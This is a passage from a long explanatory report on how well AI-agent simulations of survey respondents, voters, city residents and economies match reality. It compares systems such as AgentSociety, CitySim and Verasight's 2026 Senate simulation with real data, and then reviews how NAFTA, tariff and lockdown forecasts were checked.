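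One reviewer classified all the studies, so another might have sorted some differently. The review also leaves out agents that answer questions alone, such as those in the interview study. Interaction adds errors that don't show up when agents are surveyed one at a time. In one simulation of Reddit, for example, agents followed other users' early likes and dislikes more than real people do.

*Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) argues that the field still has no agreed standard for such tests. It calls for shared benchmarks and open data before anyone uses these simulations for important decisions.

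Jacy Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic, and argued in 2025 that simulating people with language models is a promising method. Anthis accepted in a Stanford University article (2025) that the answers are often biased, too uniform or too agreeable, and that the models do not generalise well to new settings. But rough methods had already given good results, and Anthis thought one more year of work could bring substantial improvements.

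Later results are mixed. Combining interviews with survey answers roughly halved seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured, including too little spread in answers and exaggerated effects. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers reduced the distortions further. Switching to a newer model alone helped less reliably. Morris and colleagues found that newer models did not improve the Verasight agents, and in the interview study the older GPT-4o, given only demographic facts, narrowed the spread of answers less than Opus 5.5 did.

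### Simulated customers and voters

Companies are already pursuing this technology, although these questions are unsettled. Aaru, which sells market research with simulated people, raised money in 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion. Park co-founded Simile, which grew out of the interview study and raised $100 million to simulate human decisions. The pollster Gallup began researching the technology in 2026.

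There is little public evidence for their products. Simile can point to the interview study, but Peng and colleagues note that its data are not public, so outsiders cannot fully check the result. The Columbia and Verasight studies are independent of both companies, but they tested agents the researchers built themselves, and the companies may do better with private data. A council considering such a service should ask for predictions on questions about its own city, then survey a few hundred residents and compare.

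Elections are a public test of simulated voters because everyone learns the result. Aaru's simulation had Kamala Harris narrowly winning the 2024 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won. Conventional polls had also shown a close race, so this one miss is weak evidence that the simulation was worse than a poll.

The midterm elections of November 2026 allowed a better comparison. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a simulation of 14 Senate races with GPT-6 Sol, using 1,000 simulated voters per state. The company fixed its predictions five weeks before the vote. Their root-mean-square error on the margin between the two parties, a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same date. The simulation predicted 9 of the 14 winners correctly, and the polls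 predicted 10.

The simulation leaned too far towards the Republicans by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. Without those leans, the errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points, so the simulation was also slightly worse at estimating the differences between states. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Fourteen races are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Verasight has a commercial reason to prefer real surveys. But the company tested its own system on an outcome that the language model could not have seen, which most earlier studies had not done.

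Polls of real people also varied widely in accuracy. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five organisations in up to six close Senate races. The average error ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson. These polls had an advantage over Verasight's simulation because they were taken later.

A simulation of the House elections leaned the other way. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave their simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news stories. These voters favored the Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the average of real polls. The researchers treated the gap as a sign that their agents leaned too far left. But the Democrats were on course to win by about 14 points, according to Morris (2026), in *The bad news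 — and good news — about how the polls did*, so the simulation was too high and the polls too low, each by about 5 points. One national figure is not enough to judge the agents, and the two simulations together suggest that subtracting a known political bias would not have fixed them.

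## Putting AI agents into a simulated city

An AI agent that answers survey questions accurately may still be useless in a traffic model. Planners testing a toll or a tram line need to know where, when and how people travel. Several research groups have therefore put AI agents on maps of real cities, with roads, shops and workplaces, and simulated their daily activities. One of the best-known systems is AgentSociety, from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

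### A day in AgentSociety

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes the diary of one simulated office worker. The agent commutes at 8 am, answers emails and attends a planning meeting. At 12:30 pm it stops at a grocery store, compares prices and makes lunch. At 1:30 pm it messages a friend. It works until 6 pm, cooks dinner, plays video games and goes to bed at 10 pm.

The program chooses the agent's activities by tracking how well its needs are met, including food, rest, security (which covers work) and company. By 12:30 hunger is the most pressing need, so the language model writes a plan for the lunch trip: go to a grocery store, compare prices, prepare lunch and eat.

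For the first step, the language model picks a type of place and a radius to search, taking account of the agent's age and energy and the weather. In heavy rain it may limit the search to one kilometre or keep the agent at home. The language model does not pick the shop itself. The program does that with a formula that gives each candidate a weight:

weight = density of places at that distance / distance²

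Suppose one shop is half a kilometre away, where there are 10 places per square kilometre, and another is 2 kilometres away, where there are 80. The near shop has a weight of 10 / 0.5², or 40, and the far one has a weight of 80 / 2², or 20. The program chooses at random in proportion to these weights, so the agent goes to the near shop two times out of three. Conventional travel models give distant destinations less weight in much the same way.

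A traffic simulator then moves the agent along a road network taken from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. Drivers follow rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, pedestrians wait at traffic lights, and buses run to a timetable. Afterwards the program stores two linked entries in the agent's memory, one for what happened and one for what the agent thought of it. The language model also rates six of the agent's emotions from 0 to 10. This agent is disappointed with lunch, apparently because of the prices. The program then updates the agent's needs, and the need for company becomes the most pressing.

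Piao and colleagues simulated more than 10,000 agents and counted about 5 million interactions, or roughly 490 per agent per day. In about 466 of these, the program looked up facts about the city, such as an agent's position, and only nine were messages to other agents.

The diary has face validity, and Piao and colleagues report that the simulator reproduces the results of earlier social research. In a gun control experiment, 52 per cent of agents who received only messages they agreed with became more extreme, compared with 39 per cent of those who talked freely. But echo chambers are a familiar finding, so the language model may have learned this result from its training data.

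### What CitySim adds

*CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025), from the Toyota subsidiary Woven by Toyota, extends AgentSociety. It builds each agent's persona, including personality and habits, from questionnaires. Agents also remember places. After each visit, the language model rates the place on price, atmosphere, convenience and satisfaction, and these ratings influence the agent's later choices. If an agent has never been to a café, the program estimates the café's ratings from similar ones.

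The agents also have long-term goals, which the language model revises every month. It schedules each day's sleep and work first, then meals, and leaves gaps that it fills only when the agent reaches them. For each trip, it chooses an area of the city and then a type of place, and the program picks the specific place with a formula that combines ratings and distance. The language model also decides whether the agent drives, walks or takes a train.

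Bougie and Watanabe used their simulator, CitySim, to simulate 1,000 agents in the Tokyo area. The time the agents spent on work, housework and sleep closely matched Japan's 2021 national time-use survey. Other tests were weaker. In one, GPT-4o judged which simulator's daily routines seemed most human, which tests only face validity. Another compared visits to places in the Shibuya district with Google Maps ratings, although a place can have high ratings and few visitors. The agents also went to famous brands too often.

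In the hardest test, agents modelled on 1,200 survey respondents were run for three simulated weeks and then answered questions about their well-being. CitySim scored 0.36 out of 1 for placing people in the correct category out of five, and AgentSociety scored 0.28. A conventional machine-learning method trained on real people's activities scored 0.45.

### Comparing the agents with real residents

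Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, tested both simulators against records of real movements. The records covered 504 people in Greater Paris, who had carried GPS recorders for a week and kept travel diaries, and 500 people in Shanghai, whose mobile phone records spanned ten days. They created one agent for each person, with that person's home and workplace, and ran each simulator three times in each city.

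For Shanghai they also drew a second group of 500 real people. The difference between the two real groups shows how much error to expect from chance alone. They could not do this in Paris because too few people had complete enough records.

Their main measure roughly amounts to sorting the real and simulated trips from shortest to longest, pairing them in that order, and averaging the gaps in length. If the real trips are 1, 2 and 9 kilometres and the simulated ones are 3, 6 and 15, the gaps are 2, 4 and 6, and the error is 4 kilometres. Because this compares the two populations as a whole, an agent can go to quite different places from its human counterpart without adding to the error.

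| | Paris: AgentSociety | Paris: CitySim | Shanghai: AgentSociety | Shanghai: CitySim | Shanghai: two real groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length, error in km | 14.8 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0.48 |
| Trip duration, error in minutes | 24.4 | 24.3 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 0.29 |
| Length of stay, error in hours | 4.0 | 30.2 | 4.8 | 36.4 | 0.26 |
| Visits per place, error | 9.6 | 19.5 | 12.3 | 25.0 | 2.1 |
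| Overlap in flows between areas (1 = identical) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The trip-length errors are large, especially since every agent had a real person's home and workplace, which should have made its commute accurate. Much of the error probably comes from the other trips. Santos and colleagues found that AgentSociety sometimes ignored the type of place an agent needed and picked from everything on the map. Of the 223,149 places on the Greater Paris map, 57 per cent were benches, bicycle racks, waste baskets, recycling points or post boxes, so the program could in principle send an agent looking for food to a waste basket across the region. Santos and colleagues corrected this fault in their version of CitySim, so part of its advantage over AgentSociety comes from the correction rather than from CitySim's richer psychology.

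CitySim's agents also stayed in one place far too long. Santos and colleagues trace this partly to the agents' hobbies, because the language model might look for a bird-watching site, for example, when the map listed only parks. In Paris, the error in length of stay was 30 hours, with a standard deviation of about 30 hours across the three runs.

The low overlap in flows is partly due to the small samples. This measure counts the people going from each area to each other area and calculates how much of the simulated table matches the real one. In Shanghai, the overlap was 0.14 for AgentSociety and 0.30 between two groups of real people. With areas of less than a square kilometre, it fell to 0.05 for AgentSociety and 0.09 for the real people. Five hundred people are too few to fill a table with thousands of areas, so even two real groups rarely make the same journeys. AgentSociety did about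 half as well as a second real sample, which is poor but much better than an overlap of 0.05 seems. There is no such comparison for Paris.

AgentSociety's simpler rule for choosing destinations reproduced busy places better than CitySim's elaborate one. Santos and colleagues scored how closely the agents' visits matched real ones in place and time, where a lower score means a closer match. AgentSociety scored 608 in Paris and 114 in Shanghai, while CitySim scored 749 and 433. The two real groups in Shanghai scored 6. Because the score also depends on timing, CitySim's long stays at home may explain part of the gap.

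The formula itself may be another reason. As Bougie and Watanabe print it, CitySim's weight for a place is:

weight = rating / distance^(1 + γ × (rating − 0.5))

Ratings run from 0 to 1, and γ sets how strongly they change the effect of distance. Santos and colleagues set γ to 2 and say the formula lets agents travel further for places they like. But a positive γ makes distance count more against those places. If two places are both 5 kilometres away, one rated 0.9 has a weight of 0.9 / 5^1.8, or 0.050, while one rated 0.1 has a weight of 0.1 / 5^0.2, or 0.072, so the agent would be more likely to go to the place it dislikes. The software may differ from the printed formula, but a buyer of such a system should try a few numbers like these.

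The agents reproduced what people do more accurately than when they do it. In Paris, AgentSociety's mix of activities, such as work and leisure, was close to the real one, apart from too little shopping. The order of activities was less accurate, and in many areas the busiest time was 3 to 12 hours off. Both simulators also produced too many days spent going back and forth between two places, such as home and work. The timing errors would matter to a planner deciding how much capacity a tram needs at the morning peak.

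These results have several limits. CitySim's code is not public, so Santos and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and used a language model to make up the personality traits that the original takes from questionnaires. They ran both simulators on Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from 2024 far weaker than the best models of late 2026. They also left out conversations between agents and all travel except by car. They did not run a conventional travel model on the same data, so the study cannot show that AI agents do worse than a conventional model.

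A stronger language model would probably plan more sensible days for the agents, but it would not fill the gaps in the map. When Santos and colleagues added 178,884 places from another source, the correlation of the map's density of places with that of an official French inventory rose from 0.55 to 0.80.

### Giving the language model less to do

Cost constrains these simulations as much as their limited realism does. Simulating a week in Paris with 504 agents would cost $131 to $175 at the prices of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and takes more than three days. The samples are also too small for many planning questions. If 200 of the 500 agents drive into the centre and a toll deters 12 per cent of them, that estimate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points from chance alone, compared with 0.3 points for 10,000 drivers.

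*CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026), from the same Toyota team as CitySim, still uses a language model to control the agents but adjusts them to match population statistics. It first simulates a subset of the agents. A language model compares the results with real figures and proposes a change for one group, such as having retired people go out a little earlier. Another language model writes this into those agents' instructions as a tendency, and the program rejects any wording that contains clock times, exact distances or words such as "always". The program tries many sequences of such changes, continues with those that narrow the gap between simulated and real figures, and copies the final instructions to other agents with similar personas.

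With 3,000 agents in Tokyo running on GPT-5.4-mini, CityReal closely matched the time-use survey and the number of trips in each hour. Bougie and colleagues credit the adjustment for these matches, so the matches are evidence of calibration more than of validation. Well-being is a better test. CityReal scored 0.43 on it, up from 0.38 for CitySim on the same newer model but still below the conventional method's 0.45. The adjustment may not help predict responses to a toll, since similar tuning made predictions worse in the climate experiment described earlier.

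*CityBehavEx* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026), by the same researchers who tested AgentSociety and CitySim, limits the language model's role much further. The language model writes a pool of typical daily schedules, and a much smaller model scores how well each schedule suits each type of resident. Established statistical models of human movement then decide whether a resident returns to a familiar place or tries a new one. The program can therefore simulate 100,000 residents for 75 days in about 29 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

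It was also more accurate. The average trip-length error was 1.3 kilometres in Paris and 2.0 in Shanghai, though the Shanghai error was still about four times the difference between the two real groups there. Part of this accuracy comes from calibration, because the researchers estimated the typical distance between home and work from the datasets they analysed. In a larger Shanghai run, removing the module that creates residents raised the trip-length error from 1.9 to 21.3 kilometres. CityBehavEx was weaker at sending people to the right neighbourhoods, and its Paris residents used cars for 58 per cent of trips, compared with 37 per cent in reality.

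*GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) simulates 196,608 residents of Higashihiroshima in Japan, each with a home in a particular building. Asking a language model about 200,000 people every 15 minutes would take 19.2 million requests per simulated day, so the researchers question the model in advance. They sort situations into a limited number of types, put each type to the model repeatedly and record how often it picks each option. If it keeps a retired person at home on a rainy afternoon in seven answers out of ten, the program gives every such resident a 70 per cent chance of staying in. A planner can read the resulting table and question any entry, but the residents cannot respond to a situation that is not in it.

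A council choosing between a toll and a tram needs a simulation in which the price of a trip can change how residents travel.

| System | Role of the language model | Agents in a reported run | Can a toll change how residents travel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSociety | Plans the day, picks types of place | over 10,000 | Yes, trips have a money cost |
| CitySim | Also picks areas and vehicles | 1,000 | Only if the modeller adds price to the vehicle prompt |
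| CityReal | The same, with calibrated instructions | 3,000 | Yes, cost is one of the inputs |
| CityBehavEx | Writes schedules in advance | 100,000 | No, distance and access to a car or bicycle decide |
| GenWorld | Fills in a table in advance | 196,608 | Only if the modeller adds tolls to the table |

CityBehavEx matched real movements most closely but is the least suited to this decision. In its published form, residents with cars drive every trip that is too long to walk or cycle, regardless of the toll or how good the tram is.

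### Five decision rules in Berlin

MASE-eLab's open-source project *agent-urban-planning* has compared formulas and language models on the same planning question. Its program divides Berlin into 96 zones and simulates households choosing where to live and work, then adjusts rents and wages until the choices settle. The researchers added an imaginary rapid-transit line with four stations that crosses the city in 15 minutes instead of the present 30 to 45. The line speeds up travel for only 164 of the 9,216 pairs of zones, by about 6 minutes on average, according to the project's *Shock analysis methodology*.

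The study compares five ways of making the choices. Three use formulas and differ in how they represent individual tastes. In the hybrid version, a language model estimates what each kind of household prefers and a formula makes the choice. In the full AI version, a language model scores all 96 zones as places to live and then picks workplaces. It does this once for each group of similar households, so thousands of households share a much smaller set of answers.

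The three formula versions and the hybrid all predicted that the line would raise house prices by 0.04 per cent on average, mostly near the stations. The full AI version predicted 0.16 per cent, spread across the city. The hybrid gave almost the same result as the basic formula, so the language model's estimates of preferences made little difference. The agreement among the four versions is weak support for the formulas, because they share most of their equations and data.

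MASE-eLab suggests that the full AI version captures something the formulas leave out. The formulas fix each zone's productivity, so they cannot show firms becoming more productive as the city becomes better connected, but a language model may have learned about such effects from its training text. A more mundane explanation is that the model's scores are noisy, or that a prompt instruction to rebalance the choices spread households around. Running the full AI version twice without the new line would help to distinguish these explanations, because any difference between the two runs would be noise.

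The size of the effect is unclear too. The project's documentation describes a 3 per cent rise in the city's output under the full AI version, but according to the units in the heading of its results table, the rise would be 0.03 per cent. A 3 per cent rise would be extraordinarily large for four stations.

No real line exists to check these results against, but the fall of the Berlin Wall was a much larger change that could serve as a test. The project's data come from a 2015 study by the economists Gabriel Ahlfeldt, Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf of how the Wall affected the city. Researchers could start all five versions in the divided city and compare their predictions with what happened after 1989. This would be a fair test of the formulas, but the language model would have an unfair advantage because its training data includes information about what happened.

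### Forecasting a real change

None of these teams reports forecasting the effect of a real planning change before it happened. Li and colleagues say that calibrated forecasts of traffic, evacuation or policy remain future work. *GTA* (2026) generates AI travellers for the whole of Berlin and compares them with existing travel data, which again tests how well the simulation matches present behaviour.

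CityBehavEx's run on phone records from Nagoya, which cover 60 ordinary days and 15 days of a disaster, comes closest to a test under changed conditions. The average trip-length error over the whole period was 7.0 kilometres, compared with 0.2 between two halves of the real data. Santos and colleagues call the alignment strong, but it is not strong by their own benchmark. The run was also a hindcast, meaning it simulated events that had already happened, and the program lets the modeller write special schedules for a disaster.

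A proper test would start with a change with a fixed date and good counts before and after, such as the planned 2028 rise in New York's toll from $9 to $12. The team would calibrate its agents on data from before the change, then publish the language model's version, the prompts, the map and the forecast. The forecast should give ranges for a few numbers that matter to the decision, such as vehicles entering each hour and extra bus passengers.

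The team would simulate the same residents with and without the change. It would also simulate a dummy change, such as renaming a street, to see how much the results vary when nothing important changes. Once the real change took effect, the team would compare the measured effect with its own forecast, a conventional travel model's forecast and a simple rule, such as assuming that drivers respond to the new price as they did to the old one.

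One success could be luck, so the team should repeat the exercise on smaller changes, such as new bus lanes, parking charges and road closures. Suppose the team also predicts, for each of 12 changes, which of two nearby streets will lose more traffic. Someone guessing at random would get at least 10 right only about 2 per cent of the time. Most large cities make enough such changes in a year for this test, and many already count the traffic.

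## Simulating an economic policy and checking the result

A finance ministry planning a tariff or a tax cut has fewer chances to test its simulation than a city, which can try one out on a dozen small street changes in a year. Each reform also reaches the whole country at once, and its effects are mixed with those of everything else that happens to the economy. Economists have still compared several prominent forecasts with what followed. Most of these forecasts came from three established kinds of model, which make different assumptions and suit different questions.

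### Three kinds of model

A *general-equilibrium trade model* estimates what each industry would make, import and export if tariffs changed. It represents each country as a set of industries and one household that earns and spends all the country's income. A computer then searches for the prices and wages at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Modellers start from one year's national accounts and its *input-output table*, which records how much each industry buys from every other, and set most parameters so that the model reproduces that year's data exactly (Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach, 2016, *Quantitative Trade Models*).

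A single year cannot show how buyers react when prices change, so modellers usually borrow those figures from other studies. The crucial ones are *elasticities*, which measure how strongly quantities respond to prices. Suppose a country buys equal amounts of steel from Mexico and Canada, then puts a 10 per cent tariff on Mexican steel alone. If sellers do not change their prices, the amount of Mexican steel it buys per tonne of Canadian steel becomes:

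1.10^(−elasticity)

The answer is 0.83 tonnes with an elasticity of 2 and 0.51 tonnes with an elasticity of 7. In GTAP, a trade model that many governments use, elasticities range from 1.8 for some minerals to 34.4 for gas and average about 7. Most trade models also compare an economy that has adjusted to a tariff with one that never had it, so they cannot show a recession during the adjustment.

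Central banks want to know how output and inflation will move over the next few years if they raise interest rates. Their *forward-looking macroeconomic models* assume that households and firms plan ahead. If a household can save and borrow freely and knows its future income, its best plan follows a formula:

next year's spending / this year's spending = (patience × (1 + interest rate))^(1/γ)

A patience of 0.96 means the household values next year's satisfaction 4 per cent less than this year's, and γ measures how much it dislikes uneven spending. With γ at 2, spending falls by about 1 per cent a year if the interest rate after inflation is 2 per cent, and rises by 0.9 per cent a year if the rate is 6 per cent. The higher rate leads the household to spend less now and more later, which is one way a rate rise slows the modelled economy.

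The third kind is the agent-based model, in which many households, firms and banks follow rules of thumb. For example, a firm orders more stock when its shelves empty, and a bank refuses customers with too much debt. Supply need not equal demand, so goods can go unsold and workers can lose their jobs. Economists use these models to study how a shock spreads and who goes bankrupt, and more recently to forecast. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) identifies a 1974 model of the United States by the economist Bergmann as the first one built on real data.

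### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a pattern in old data may disappear as soon as a government relies on it. Suppose that in the past, unemployment was half a point lower for every extra point of inflation. A government relying on that pattern would expect to cut unemployment by 2 points if it let inflation rise from 2 to 6 per cent. But the pattern arose because workers had not expected the price rises, so firms could charge more while still paying the old wages. Once workers expect 6 per cent inflation, they ask for pay rises to match, and firms no longer have a reason to hire more of them.

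Trade models have a similar problem. Kehoe and colleagues cite work by Kim Ruhl showing that trade responds more to a permanent cut in costs than to a temporary one. Selling in a new country has an upfront cost, and few firms will pay it for a price advantage that may disappear in a year. An elasticity estimated from ordinary economic fluctuations will therefore be too low to predict the effect of a trade agreement.

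Forward-looking models are the main response to the critique. They represent people's goals and constraints, which should stay the same under a new policy, and recalculate what people do. This works only if people plan as the model assumes. Agent-based models are more vulnerable to the critique, because a rule of thumb that fits behaviour under the old policy may not fit it under the new one.

### What economists forecast for NAFTA

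The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994 and removed nearly all tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Policymakers relied mainly on general-equilibrium trade models to judge it. *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe and Kehoe) summarises the work of four teams, who predicted a gain worth 2 to 5 per cent of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1 per cent for the United States and nothing for Canada. Nobody can check these figures directly, because they compare each economy with how it would have done without NAFTA, and a currency crisis hit Mexico within a year of the agreement taking effect.

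The forecasts for each industry are easier to check. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003; final version 2005) found that three of the most prominent models "drastically underestimated" the effect on North American trade and missed much of the difference between industries. In a later talk, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, Kehoe compared a model by Horacio Sobarzo with a simple rule. The rule predicts that trade will grow most in industries where much of it is in products that the countries have hardly traded before. The table shows 6 of the 21 industries.

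| Mexican imports from the US and Canada, relative to Mexico's GDP | Actual change, 1989–2009 | Sobarzo's model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beverages | +189% | −2% | +143% |
| Chemicals | +219% | −3% | +116% |
| Metal products | +95% | +10% | +91% |
| Iron and steel | +92% | +18% | +116% |
| Clothing | +29% | +5% | +108% |
| Petroleum | −71% | −7% | +68% |

Across all the industries, weighted by size, the correlation with actual growth was −0.12 for the model and 0.47 for the rule. Much besides NAFTA happened in those 20 years, so a model of tariffs alone could not have matched the size of the changes. That is a weaker excuse for the model's errors in ranking the industries by growth. The comparison is a little unfair to Sobarzo, who made a forecast, because Kehoe arrived at the rule after seeing which products had grown.

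Kehoe and colleagues then tested both methods on four later agreements, such as the one between the United States and Australia, which give eight sets of exports. They ran the GTAP model with the tariffs removed and compared its predictions with trade growth from 2002 to 2015. The average correlation was zero for GTAP and 0.49 for the rule, and the rule did better in all eight cases. A correlation of 0.49 explains only about a quarter of the variation, but a government using GTAP to pick the industries that would gain most would have done no better, on average, than choosing at random.

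The calibration method suggests why. If Mexico bought almost no American scissors in the base year, the calibration attributes this to Mexican buyers' tastes, so cutting the tariff in the model only multiplies a tiny number by a modest factor. In reality, a lower tariff can make it profitable for an exporter to enter the market for the first time. Mexico's imports of scissors and blades from its two partners grew by 175 per cent.

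Kehoe and colleagues want policymakers to keep using these models because they see no realistic alternative for the questions the models address. The simple rule, for instance, cannot estimate the effect on wages or tax revenue.

### Separating a policy from everything else

A wrong forecast does not prove that the model was wrong about the policy. *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe, 2014) compares a model's predictions with actual price changes for nine kinds of goods and services after Spain replaced a complicated set of sales taxes with a value-added tax in 1986. The correlation was −0.08 when the model included only the tax reform, and 0.94 when the modellers added that year's fall in the oil price and a drought.

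The outside shocks without the reform already gave a correlation of 0.87, so most of the success on prices came from events that nobody could have forecast in 1985. The model did better on tax revenue, the question it was built for. With the reform alone, the correlation across five items of the public finances was 0.99. But it put the extra revenue from indirect taxes at 3.3 per cent of GDP, against an actual 2.4 per cent, so a government that budgeted on the forecast would have had a shortfall.

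*Putting Quantitative Models to the Test* (Adão, Costinot and Donaldson, 2024) proposes a way to isolate a policy's effect. Suppose a model predicts that a tariff will raise the price of washing machines by 20 per cent and leave the price of untariffed kettles unchanged. If washing machines go up by 23 per cent and kettles by 3, the model missed both by 3 points. Something else, such as shipping costs, probably raised both prices, and the model may be right about the tariff. If kettles go up by 3 per cent but washing machines by only 13, the model was 7 points too high on washing machines and 3 too low on kettles, so it overestimated the tariff's effect. If a model is right about the tariffs, its misses across thousands of goods should be unrelated to them, provided the government did not choose its tariffs because of whatever else was moving prices.

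The three economists applied this test to a model of the trade war between the United States and China in 2018 and 2019. The test did not reject the model's prediction for American welfare, though it rejected some individual predictions. It also rejected versions of the model with different elasticities, so it could detect errors. But the modellers had estimated their elasticities from the same tariffs after the event, so this was a weaker test than a forecast.

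### The 2025 tariffs

The average US tariff rose from 2.4 per cent to 9.6 per cent in 2025, the highest level in 80 years, according to *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026). Economists made dire predictions after President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country that April. *The Tariff War That Wasn't* (Khor, 2026) argues that these predictions did not come true partly because forecasters overlooked the president's habit of backing down.

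The arithmetic supports him. The Tax Foundation, a US research group, counts more than 50 changes to the tariffs after the spring. By its measure the tariff rate peaked at 21.5 per cent and had fallen to 13.6 per cent by the end of the year. If the damage grows in proportion to the rise from 2.4 per cent, a forecaster who assumed that the peak would last would have overstated it by about 70 per cent, even with a perfect model of the economy. Forecasters who expected a full trade war would have erred further, since few countries except China retaliated. (The Tax Foundation's final rate is higher than 9.6 per cent partly because buyers moved away from heavily taxed goods. With the 2024 mix of imports, Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's own figure is 12.5 per cent.)

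Once the tariffs are known, simple arithmetic gives a reasonable estimate of their effect on prices. The new tariffs cost importers about 0.80 per cent of GDP. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that foreign sellers absorbed about a tenth of this by cutting their prices. American consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so if consumers paid the rest, consumer prices would rise by about 1.1 per cent. The true figure should be lower, because some tariffs fall on machinery and some shops accept smaller profits.

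Estimates based on actual prices are close to this. Retail Dive reported that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, first put the short-term price rise at 1.3 per cent. By April 2026 the lab had cut its estimate to between 0.5 and 1 per cent, according to *US Tariffs Hiked Consumer Prices By 0.5% To 1%, Report Says* (Pinner, 2026). Three economists at the US central bank found that the tariffs had raised the price of core goods (those other than food and energy) by 3.1 per cent, according to *Federal Reserve* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason. Core goods are roughly a fifth of consumer spending, so this adds about 0.6 per cent to prices overall.

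Trade is the harder case, because imports rose in 2025. In *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse*, Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues (2026) used a forward-looking model of the central-bank type and attributed the rise to the boom in AI investment. They estimate that without the boom, imports would have fallen by 10 per cent and economic activity by 0.7 per cent. A model could therefore have been right about the effect of the tariffs and still have predicted the wrong direction for imports. The explanation is plausible, but they built their model after they knew the outcome.

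The most important question is whether the country gained or lost, but there is no firm measurement to compare with any forecast. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal put the net effect between a loss of 0.13 per cent of GDP and a gain of 0.10 per cent, depending on whether foreign sellers cut their prices across the board, which cannot be determined from the data. Their estimate also relies on a trade model, the same framework that passed the test on the earlier trade war. The timing of the effects is uncertain as well. The economist Jeffrey Frankel, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, expected more of them to appear in 2026.

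### Forecasting a whole economy

The best-known agent-based forecasts come from a model of the Austrian economy that Poledna, Miess and colleagues published in 2023. It represents the economy at full scale, with a simulated counterpart for each household and firm. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* reports that, on data the modellers had not used to build it, the model could compete with a central-bank type of model and a *vector autoregression*, a statistical method that extends past relationships among a few series such as output and inflation.

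So a model with millions of agents was about as accurate as a few equations. That is respectable, since earlier agent-based models were seldom accurate enough to compare, but it does not justify the expense if a ministry only wants to forecast next year's growth. The agent-based model is worth paying for when a ministry needs estimates the equations cannot provide, such as which industries a wave of migration would affect.

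Later work improved on the Austrian model in some respects. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) describes a version with more realistic rules and more systematic calibration. This version had smaller errors in tests on 38 countries. For Austria from 2015 to 2018, it predicted household consumption well, but every model in the comparison predicted investment poorly.

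It is not clear how much the agents' behaviour contributes to such forecasts. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) reports forecasts of similar quality for Austria from a far simpler simulation with about 183,000 times fewer agent steps. Both models have 64 industries and take the links between them from an input-output table, and the paper concludes that the table accounts for the accuracy. That may be right, but the forecasts may also be similar because Austria's output grows smoothly and almost any sensible method will predict it. Running the simple model with a scrambled table would show whether the table matters.

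Central banks have also explored agent-based models of housing. A limit on large mortgages shuts out some buyers, which lowers prices for others and may change what landlords buy. These effects would not appear in a model with one average household. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which describes free software for agent-based economics, cites a 2021 Bank of Italy working paper on the property market and a 2025 study of how rules for lenders affect housing in Britain. The Bank of England had already limited mortgages of 4.5 or more times the borrower's income in 2014. Such research can help officials judge a rule, but its publication is not evidence that they used a simulation to set one.

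### Britain's lockdown recession

The most impressive forecast came from a model in which industries, rather than individual people, follow rules of thumb. On 21 May 2020 a team at Oxford University released *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, which predicted that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than at the end of 2019. The later official estimate was 22.1 per cent. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median forecast of banks and research institutes that May was 16.6 per cent and the Bank of England's was 30 per cent. The Oxford forecast was published before the outcome was known, although the quarter was already half over.

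The model simulates 55 industries day by day. Each industry takes orders, uses up its stock of supplies and produces as much as its workers and supplies allow. Industry analysts rated whether each industry could carry on for two months without each of its supplies, and only a shortage of critical supplies can halt production in the model. The team used these ratings because the standard production formulas gave unrealistic results in a lockdown. One formula requires supplies in fixed proportions, so closing restaurants would stop steel production because steelworks buy canteen meals. Another lets firms swap supplies freely, so a steelworks could replace its iron with more canteen meals.

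Pichler and colleagues later examined how much of their success was luck. Severe shocks combined with the fixed recipe made the modelled economy collapse almost completely, while mild shocks combined with flexible production gave no deep recession. Several combinations in between predicted total output accurately. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that they chose the right combination, because overestimating the shock can offset overestimating how flexibly industries can produce.

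The forecasts for individual industries had errors that are not visible in the total. The original forecast missed by 14 percentage points on average, and even with hindsight the team reduced this only to about 12. The model was better at ranking industries, with a correlation of 0.75 between predicted and actual falls, but it failed on car making and air transport. The 2020 paper was meant to advise the government on which industries to reopen, and for that purpose the industry figures mattered more than the total.

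### AI agents as households and firms

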